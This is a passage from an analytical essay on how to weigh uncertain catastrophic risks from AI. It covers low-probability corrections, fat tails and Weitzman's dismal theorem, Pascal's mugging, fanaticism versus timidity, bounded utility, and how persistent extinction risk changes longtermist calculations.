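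One test case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Such a number may follow correctly from the physics, but nobody should be that confident that the physics is complete.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the habit of giving every unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance, noting that the probability of 20 coins all landing heads is less than one in a million. The same correction answers this argument, because if there is a one in a thousand chance that the coins are double-headed, the probability of 20 heads is about one in a thousand.

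Doubts about an argument can raise an estimate that is already close to zero by much more than they can lower it, because there is almost no room below it. At 10%, the correction can go either way and is usually small in proportion. A second, independent argument reduces the effect of these doubts. If each argument in the example has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability falls to about two in a billion. In practice, safety arguments are seldom independent because they tend to share assumptions.

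For AI, the correction matters most for confident optimists. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01%, but allows a 5% chance that their whole picture of AI is wrong and a 2% risk if so, should raise their estimate to about 0.11%. Someone who is almost certain of doom should lower their estimate for the same reason. The correction also applies to estimates of very good outcomes, since a growth model that rules out an economy growing at 30% a year might be wrong.

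### The same capabilities bring gains and dangers

It is hard to estimate the benefits and dangers of AI separately and subtract one from the other, because both grow with what AI can do. A system that can find the flaws in a hospital's software can help people fix them or attack the hospital.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) sets out three beliefs common among people who expect superintelligence soon: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Anyone who accepts all three should consider both extreme gains and extinction more likely. Newport (2026) replies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build such machines and that larger language models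 won't be nearly enough. If Newport is right, both outcomes are less likely.

Ignoring this link leads to mistakes in the arithmetic. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of becoming superintelligent. If it does, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the world gains 100 points. If it doesn't, the world gains 1 point with no risk of catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 4%, and the average gain without that risk would be 20.8 points. Someone who multiplies 20.8 by 96% will get an expected gain of 20.0 points. The correct figure is 16.8, because catastrophe occurs only in futures that would otherwise have gained 100.

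Of those 16.8 points, 16 come from superintelligence. A policy that prevented it would remove all of the danger but also cut the expected gain to 1 point, a loss of 94%. For the same reason, we cannot tell whether the expected value has risen or fallen from the news alone that AI is more powerful than expected.

The link between gains and dangers is not fixed, however, because a capability can also reduce the danger it creates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the example of automated tools that search software for vulnerabilities. These tools have long been far better at the task than unaided people, and they are freely available, including to criminals. But defenders made them a standard part of security and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. The essay accepts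 that AI may upset this balance again and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. The link therefore depends partly on how well defenders prepare, so estimating the overall impact means forecasting that too.

### People react to forecasts

The risk from AI is hard to estimate partly because forecasts can change it. The risk depends on what governments, companies and the public do, and they read the forecasts. Astronomers don't have this problem when they predict an asteroid's path, because what they publish doesn't affect it.

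Belief in very powerful AI can be a reason to slow down or a reason to race, and the two have opposite effects on the risk. Both reactions appeared in September 2026. After several Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people within years, Newport described a "tsunami of media attention". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) noted that the AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were now backing calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations the same month that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

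Reactions also make it unclear what a stated probability means. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without new precautions and 2% if governments take them, and a forecaster thinks governments are 75% likely to act. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 4%. If ministers read this, decide that 4% is tolerable and cancel the precautions, the risk becomes 10%. If they are alarmed and make sure to act, it becomes 2%. To decide whether to take the precautions, ministers need the separate estimates of 10% and 2% rather than the overall 4%.

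Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the sake of the climate. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making AI controllable anyway in order to sell it. Forecasters can still give a separate probability for each policy, just as LEAP's panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, so one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay went too far in concluding that the missing baseline makes probabilities useless for AI. But forecasters then have to define the policies precisely and predict how well each would work.

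### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider three ways to justify an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to compare the risk with similar past cases, but in their view there is no reference class. The second is to deduce the risk from theory, as physics allows for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on forecasters' opinions, which differ by orders of magnitude.

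A forecaster's track record is practically useless for detecting a habit of exaggerating the risk of rare disasters, even though people often trust forecasters because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common method. The logarithmic score even encourages exaggeration, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is infinite.

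Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a restriction based on a guess is hard to justify to the people it affects. They therefore prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

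The usual reply is that a government still has to decide, and its decision will assume something about the probability even if nobody states it. Suppose a restriction would make the world 1 point worse off but halve the chance of a catastrophe that would make it 500 points worse off. By expected value, the restriction is worth having if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.4%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower. Hickman (2024) makes a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. If restrictions would increase the risk, by how much? If good policies suit a range of estimates, what range?

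The reply is correct, but rejecting the restriction implies only that the government thinks the probability is below a threshold. It does not imply even that if the government doubts that the restriction would work or thinks it illegitimate. Needing a number also does not make any particular number reliable.

How much the unreliability matters depends on where the threshold lies. A threshold of 0.4% falls between the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction from AI, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so those forecasts can't settle whether to adopt the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies in full here. If the loss from the restriction were 0.1 points, the threshold would be 0.04%, and both medians would be high enough to justify adopting it. If the loss were 20 points, the threshold would be 8%, and both would be too low. In cases like these two,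 even a rough range is enough to decide, provided the true risk isn't far outside it.

The thought experiment about scoring is convincing, but it gives no reason to prefer low estimates. It shows that a good record on everyday questions can't confirm a forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction, whether that estimate is 1% or one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their position but kept the objection. In April 2025 they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They added that it is uncertain even whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. Making powerful AI widely available, for example, could help society defend itself against ordinary misuse but make a superintelligence harder to contain. They also called catastrophic loss of control a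 "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before better measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports research but leaves open what a government should do before the results come in.

Their 2026 essay for the same institute puts more weight on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It sets a higher bar for restrictions based on harms that have not yet occurred, but does not rule out such restrictions. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that treating AI as a normal technology is right "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In a separate post, Narayanan wrote that human control could break down if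 that process ran without people, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Narayanan also denied in that post that Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI now does meant that this was close.

This partly answers Hickman, since a government can watch for a named event without agreeing on a probability. It still has to decide how much to spend on watching and what to do if the event occurs. On the other hand, the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 had new evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research, but no new way to calculate how likely the result is to be catastrophic.

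## When do extreme outcomes dominate the average?

The thousand imagined futures included no loss larger than 500 points. If larger losses are possible, the average also depends on whether their probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow.

A tail is thin if probability falls at least as quickly as in an exponential tail, where each extra unit of loss divides the probability by the same factor. In a typical fat tail, probability falls as a power of the loss, so each doubling of the loss divides the probability by the same factor.

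The table compares three tails. In the thin tail, every extra unit of loss halves the probability. In the steep fat tail, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, and in the shallow fat tail it is ten times less likely. Each figure in brackets is the probability times the loss, which is what that row adds to the average.

| Loss | Thin tail | Steep fat tail | Shallow fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
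| 1 | 10% (0.1) | 10% (0.1) | 10% (0.1) |
| 10 | 0.02% (0.002) | 0.1% (0.01) | 1% (0.1) |
| 100 | below 10⁻³⁰ (almost 0) | 0.001% (0.001) | 0.1% (0.1) |
| 1,000 | almost 0 (almost 0) | 0.00001% (0.0001) | 0.01% (0.1) |
| Sum if the rows continue for ever | 0.102 | 0.111 | infinite |

The steep tail is fat, but its sum converges to a finite value because each row adds only a tenth as much as the row above. In the shallow tail every row adds 0.1, so the sum depends entirely on the largest loss included. It is 0.4 if losses stop at 1,000, 0.7 if they stop at a million, and grows without limit if they have no maximum.

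Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of a planner who must decide how close to a geological fault people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year and settles on a distance of 100 metres, then adds rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance rises but converges to a limit, the tail matters, but the planner can still reach a decision. If it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 and never converges, there is no best distance. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance.

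Ordinary experience is a poor guide to whether a risk has a thin or a fat tail. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of global warming. Both put the chance of warming above 4.5°C at about 10%, but the chance of warming above 20°C is 0.0045% in the thin-tailed forecast and 1.7% in the fat-tailed one, nearly 400 times as high. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which forecast was right.

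### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people have little evidence about extremes, and that the expected benefit of insurance against catastrophe can then be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The argument starts with the need to estimate how widely outcomes vary, because an error in that estimate can make extreme outcomes much more likely. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. The chance of a result at least five standard deviations below the mean is about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the true standard deviation is twice the estimate. In that case, the same result is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean,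 which raises its overall probability to about one in 1,600.

Someone who estimates the spread from a limited number of observations can't completely rule out any spread, however large. Averaging over all possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's t-distribution, whose tails follow a power law. More observations make the tails fall faster, but no finite number makes them thin.

The next step concerns the value of consumption to people who have very little. Economists often use CRRA utility, which stands for constant relative risk aversion:

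U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here C is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of C. The value of one more unit, called marginal utility, is C^(−γ). If γ is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and cutting consumption to 1% of its original level makes it 10,000 times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

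Expected marginal utility multiplies these values by their probabilities and adds them up. If y is the logarithm of consumption and f(y) its probability density, the sum is

∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

As y falls, marginal utility grows exponentially, while the probability density shrinks only as a power of |y|. Suppose γ is 2 and the density falls as the tenth power. Moving y from −20 to −40 then divides the density by 1,024 but multiplies marginal utility by more than 200 quadrillion. The integral is infinite, so a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth any sacrifice today, and society should apparently give up nearly all its income to secure it.

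In his more careful formal statement, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and shows that the expected value grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Prior knowledge must not cap the spread or make very large spreads too improbable. The logarithm of consumption must have a fat tail, which is a much stronger condition than a fat tail in consumption itself. A catastrophe must be able to push everyone's consumption arbitrarily close to zero, and marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman (2011) notes in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that γ must also be above 1 for people to be willing to pay almost everything.

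The theorem also doesn't include any policy that could change the risk. As Nordhaus points out, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence, however bad they were.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Nordhaus objects mainly to placing infinite value on avoiding zero consumption. CRRA utility with γ above 1 implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000), but no society behaves this way. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

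He also looked for very fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The probability of a collapse fell with its size, roughly as a power law with an exponent of 4.2 across all the disasters and 2.4 for output declines of more than 70%. He calculated that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were above one plus that exponent, which he considered implausibly high. The worst collapses are less reassuring, because they imply a threshold of about 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual for γ. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

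Pindyck keeps the fat tail but caps marginal utility once consumption falls to some very low level. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and γ is 2. His formulas give these values for expected marginal utility, which would be 1 with no warming.

| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
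| One-eleventh of normal | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% of normal | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% of normal | 13.0 | 298 |
| 0.01% of normal | 13.0 | 1,390 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity. In the top row, the thin-tailed forecast even gives the stronger case for action, because it puts more probability on moderate warming. It gives a 36% chance of more than 2°C, compared with 23% for the fat-tailed forecast.

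Pindyck adds that society can't spend nearly everything on each of several threats. If each of 12 possible catastrophes, taken alone, justified spending 10% of GDP, the total would be 120%.

Weitzman accepted that the infinity was unrealistic and called it a "side show". He was concerned about how much the answer depends on the choice of limit. Lowering the limit from 1% of normal consumption to 0.01%, a range in which nobody has relevant experience, makes the result in the fat-tail column 22 times as large but barely changes the one in the thin-tail column.

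Weitzman's example sets the limit using λ, the value of avoiding death or the end of civilisation, in multiples of present consumption. When γ is 2, his equations imply that people should give up a fraction qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability q. Studies of how much people pay to avoid fatal risks suggest that λ is about 100 for a single life. At that value, people should give up 33% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Weitzman thought λ might be much higher for civilisation. The figure rises to 83% if λ is 1,000 and to 98% if λ is 10,000.

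In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman responded to Nordhaus's attack on CRRA utility by saying that "he is making my case for me". Nordhaus used the same function in his own climate models, so if its behaviour near zero consumption is unacceptable, his results depend on an arbitrary choice too.

The replies show that a fat tail does not require spending everything, and Weitzman's answer shows that removing the infinity does not produce a reliable number. The published version of Nordhaus's paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that there is "no universal rule" for when to apply cost-benefit analysis. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested a climate-economy model with fat-tailed inputs and found that its welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but that the weight given to future generations could still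 matter.

### Extinction as a finite loss

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of threats perhaps comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Neither worked out what the theorem would imply for AI, so the steps below extend their arguments.

The learning step applies easily to AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many possible AI catastrophes have never occurred and that nobody has imagined some of them. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probabilities and losses. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, with scenarios such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

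In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, the loss from each catastrophe follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. There have been no AI catastrophes to check this assumption against. For climate, Nordhaus could at least argue from ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Nobody has comparable data for setting an upper limit on the effects of superintelligence.

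The step from a fat tail to an infinite loss is harder to apply to AI, because AI can't kill more people than there are. The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments will pay to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in US policy. Weitzman equated it to about 200 years of an average American's income, and calculated that avoiding a 5% chance of the "death of humanity" would be worth ten years' income per person. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By Weitzman's method, avoiding the first risk would be worth six years' income per person, and avoiding the second would be worth about nine months'.

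These sums are large but finite, and their ratio is the ratio of the two probabilities. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and the loss from it has a fixed value, the expected loss can never exceed that value. The probability of extinction then matters much more than how the tail would continue beyond extinction. Pindyck similarly argues that a significant chance of a near-existential climate disaster justifies action if people can do something about it, whether the tail is fat or thin.

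The loss can become infinite again if it includes everyone who might have lived later. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year. If that risk is 0.1%, the expected future is about 1,000 years. But suppose nobody knows the risk, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving t years is then

∫₀¹ (1 − r)ᵗ dr = 1/(t + 1)

where r is the yearly risk. For any known r above zero, the chance of surviving falls exponentially with time. Averaging over the unknown r turns this into a power law, which is Weitzman's mechanism at work in a different problem. The expected number of future years is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which has no limit.

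The starting assumption is crude, since it gives humanity only an even chance of surviving the first year. Updating on humanity's long survival so far changes the scale of the distribution but leaves the same kind of tail. The average is still infinite because the yearly risk could be extremely close to zero.

Applying a discount rate, which gives welfare less weight for each year it lies in the future, makes the total finite but dependent on the rate. At 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for about as much as 100 years of the present, and at 0.1% for about 1,000 years. Under a person-affecting view, the lives that extinction would prevent don't count. People who do count them have a strong reason to avoid extinction from AI, because the future population could be vast. They would have an equally strong reason to build AI if it reduced the other threats to human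 survival.

### Unlimited gains

Good outcomes can have a fat tail too. In Weitzman's model the t-distribution is symmetrical, so not knowing the spread makes both ruin and extreme wealth more likely. Whether either extreme dominates the average depends on the shape of the utility function. The table shows, for three values of γ, how much better or worse various levels of consumption would be than today's.

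| Consumption, compared with today | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching zero | −2 | no limit | no limit |
| One-hundredth | −1.8 | −4.6 | −99 |
| 100 times | +18 | +4.6 | +0.99 |
| 10,000 times | +198 | +9.2 | +0.9999 |
| Rising without limit | no limit | no limit | +1 |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is only 1 point better than today's consumption, and halving consumption is 1 point worse. Only the bad tail can dominate the average, because losses have no limit. When γ is 0.5, only the good tail can dominate, because losing everything is just 2 points worse than today's consumption and the possible gain has no limit.

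Nordhaus reports a result that the economist John Geweke published in 2001, before the dismal theorem. If the logarithm of consumption has a t-distribution, expected utility is infinite for every value of γ except 1. Nordhaus calls it negative infinity, which is correct when γ is above 1, the case he goes on to discuss. When γ is below 1, expected utility is positive infinity, because this utility function is never negative.

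For superintelligence, the same ignorance can support the opposite policy. Someone with a γ of 0.5 might think that each hundredfold increase in consumption is ten times less likely than the last. Each increase also makes utility ten times as large, so every step adds the same amount to the average, as in the shallow fat tail. The expected gain is infinite, while extinction would reduce this person's utility by 2 points if it is no worse than having nothing. They should therefore build superintelligence even if they think there is a 99% chance that it will kill them.

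Few people have such a low γ. A majority of respondents to Kimball and colleagues' income survey were in the most cautious group, whose answers, taken at face value, imply a γ above about 3.8. So for gains in consumption, there is a good case that the bad tail matters more. For people whose utility has a ceiling, even the growth models in which AI makes consumption infinite imply only a finite gain. But this case depends on how people value wealth, and a fat tail alone would not establish it. It also covers only part of what AI might bring, because total utility can still grow without limit if the number of people can.

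If gains and losses each sum to infinity, the average is undefined. Suppose both follow the shallow fat tail from the first table, so that each row adds 0.1 for gains and subtracts 0.1 for losses. Counting gains up to a million and losses up to a thousand gives an average of +0.3, while swapping the two limits gives −0.3. Ignoring all outcomes with probabilities below some tiny threshold would also make the sum finite, but that rule needs its own justification.

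## Should very small probabilities count in full?

Tiny probabilities can cause trouble for expected values even when every number is finite. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal values the contents at about one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up. Pascal always maximises expected value and sees no limit to the value of happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

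Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

Earlier in the story, while the mugger is still offering money, Pascal treats bigger promises as less believable. He sees one chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times what is in the wallet, and a much smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. If his belief always fell faster than the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. But it is hard to see why a magician who can grant 1,000 quadrillion days should be a hundred times less likely than one who can grant 10 quadrillion.

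### A million lives from a minute change in risk

One well-known argument for making extinction a priority has a similar form and needs no magic. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from a deliberately low estimate of humanity's future. If people last about a million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species, and 10 billion of them live in each century, there are 10¹⁴ lives to come. Now suppose somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point, or one part in 100 million:

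10¹⁴ × 0.00000001 = 1,000,000

If future lives count as much as present ones, this is as good as saving a million people. Saving that many with malaria nets would cost $4 billion, at Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 a life.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future is 10²⁴ lives, which makes the same reduction worth ten quadrillion lives. The estimate is so high because they give some weight to space settlement and conscious digital beings. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way would alone contribute 10³² lives. The main estimate therefore relies on small probabilities twice, for the change in risk and for the enormous future. Greaves and MacAskill give the lower figures partly for readers who distrust this. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) makes the parallel with Pascal's mugging explicit by describing a stranger in a pub who argues for a free pint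 by appealing to the long-term future instead of magic.

### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is difficult to maintain consistently that Pascal should keep his wallet, though this may seem obvious. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade. Each further offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

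| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Someone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. Philosophers call such a person a fanatic, meaning someone who will give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.

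Someone who refuses one of the trades may be timid, meaning that at some point they would turn down a slightly less likely prize no matter how much larger it was. For example, a person who stops after 100 trades has a 90.5% chance of an unimaginably long life. If they are timid at that point, they would reject a 90.4% chance of a longer life, however many years it added.

The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This breaks transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person with such preferences might pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back. The exact numbers don't matter, since a chain of slight reductions can lead from certainty to any probability above zero. So anyone who ranks gambles over a good that can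 increase without limit must be fanatical, timid or intransitive.

Beckstead and Thomas have a further argument against timidity, which may look like the least bad of these options. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might refuse to reduce that chance to 9.9%, however many more lives a win would save. Now suppose a winning ticket instead saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That is surely an improvement, because the likely result saves ten times as many people and the unlikely one saves only one fewer. Each further round multiplies the likely number by ten and subtracts one from the unlikely number. After 1,000 rounds the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the trade the timid person refused. They must object to at least one of those rounds or give up transitivity.

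### In defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) concludes that fanaticism is the most plausible option. In its test case, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Under fanaticism, the donor should fund the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

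Most people recoil at the idea that very small probabilities should count in full. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts that first impressions can mislead but finds that the objection to fanaticism grows stronger with reflection. The experiments show that people handle a 1% risk badly. It is less clear that these results discredit a judgement about one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, which someone can make slowly and with the arithmetic in front of them.

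Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism begin with a chain of steps like the devil's, but Wilkinson grants that a determined opponent could reject one of them. Wilkinson then argues that doing so has worse consequences. People who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on distant events that they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. They may also refuse a gamble even though they know they would accept it if they learned more, whatever they learned.

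Fanatics face a similar problem in a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds half a ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If the prizes are happy days instead of ducats, a fanatic who maximises expected value will want to exchange any prize they win for another game, and will give up something extra to do so. They know before the first toss that they will do this whatever the result. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes such cases as evidence against fanaticism and defends an intermediate view, on which rational people may differ, within limits, over how much weight to give very unlikely outcomes.

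### Ignoring small probabilities

According to a forum discussion called *People neglect small probability events*, Bernoulli suggested treating a game of more than five coin tosses as impossible. The chance of such a game is 1 in 32. The naturalist Buffon later proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) revives the idea and argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

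Monton argues, in part, that people only live once, so nobody can make enough one-in-a-quadrillion bets to expect to win one. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns the whole world, where so many people make decisions that even very unlikely bets will sometimes succeed. This is a reasonable answer for independent bets, such as thousands of medical research projects. It works less well for human extinction, because everyone who tries to prevent it is betting on the same event.

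A more technical problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely people describe it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and each exact version has a probability below any threshold. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Likewise, a 3% chance of extinction from AI over 75 years is well above Buffon's threshold, but it averages only about one in a million per day. Barrington (2022) makes the same objection in *Deontological decision theory* and adds that people who ignore small risks become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

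Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, though they don't endorse it. It uses the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, up to some fixed total probability, only to break ties. Splitting extinction into days then makes no difference, because all the days belong to the same bad end of the range. However, Tarsney notes the philosopher Petra Kosonen's result that people who follow this rule can still accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

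Repeated risks are a problem for any threshold. Someone who follows Buffon can ignore a 1-in-20,000 risk of death, but if they take that risk every day for 50 years, they have a 60% chance of dying from it. They could apply the threshold to the whole 50 years instead, but then they need a rule for which choices to group together and whether to include other people's.

Nobody has a principled way to set the threshold either. The philosopher Nick Smith argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so if they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they must also be allowed to ignore those within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that the new threshold would need a margin too, and so would the next, until people could ignore everything. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* avoids a universal threshold by arguing that evidence is often too coarse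 to support any definite probability for a very unlikely event, and that rounding down to zero is then sometimes reasonable. This seems right about the mugger, but it would not justify rounding down every poorly understood risk, because some of those risks could be likely.

### A ceiling on value

The mugging also fails if Pascal's utility is bounded. Suppose no amount of extra life could be worth more to him than a million ordinary happy days. At one chance in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer is worth a ten-billionth of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet without having to ignore the small probability.

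Bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on value, is compatible with standard expected utility theory and respects transitivity, so it has to be timid, meaning that people whose lives are already close to the ceiling will refuse almost any risk for further gains. A ceiling may be plausible for one person's life, but it is harder to accept for the good of the world, because it implies that saving a village matters less if enough other people are doing well.

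The other people could even be in a galaxy beyond our reach, which Beckstead and Thomas imagine may or may not be full of good lives. If it is full, the world is already close to the upper limit on utility, so whatever we add counts for almost nothing. Because of this galaxy, which neither project affects, a person with bounded utility could turn down one project in favour of another that creates a trillionth as many good lives with a trillionth of the probability.

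Tarsney points out that a ceiling on utility doesn't necessarily weaken the case for preventing extinction. Suppose extinction scores 0, the ceiling is 1, and a long and flourishing future scores 0.999999. Saving 1,000 people today can improve that future by at most 0.000001. Reducing the probability of extinction by two in a million adds about 0.000002 to the average score, which is better unless saving the 1,000 people adds a lot to the score of futures that end in extinction. Bounded utility can therefore support arguments about tiny changes in extinction risk, even if someone adopts it to escape them.

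### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected values for the sake of argument and questions the size of the future instead. Preventing extinction this century secures a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Survival this century is then worth

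v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Reducing this century's risk by an amount d is worth d × v/r. Even eliminating this century's risk (d = r) is worth only v, the value of a single century. The table shows how this changes Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, assuming 10 billion lives per century.

| Risk in every century | Expected centuries | Expected lives | Value of cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million |
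|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 40 billion | 400 lives |
| 1% | 100 | 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 trillion | 1 million lives |

Their lower estimate of 10¹⁴ lives corresponds to a risk of only 0.01% a century. By contrast, the median guess among people due to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. If extinction alone were that likely in every century, the million lives would fall to 400.

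People who expect a vast future usually reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 25% this century and 0.01% in each later century, the figure returns to about a million lives. A superintelligence that people can control might reduce the risk this much by protecting them from other threats. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a steep and permanent fall.

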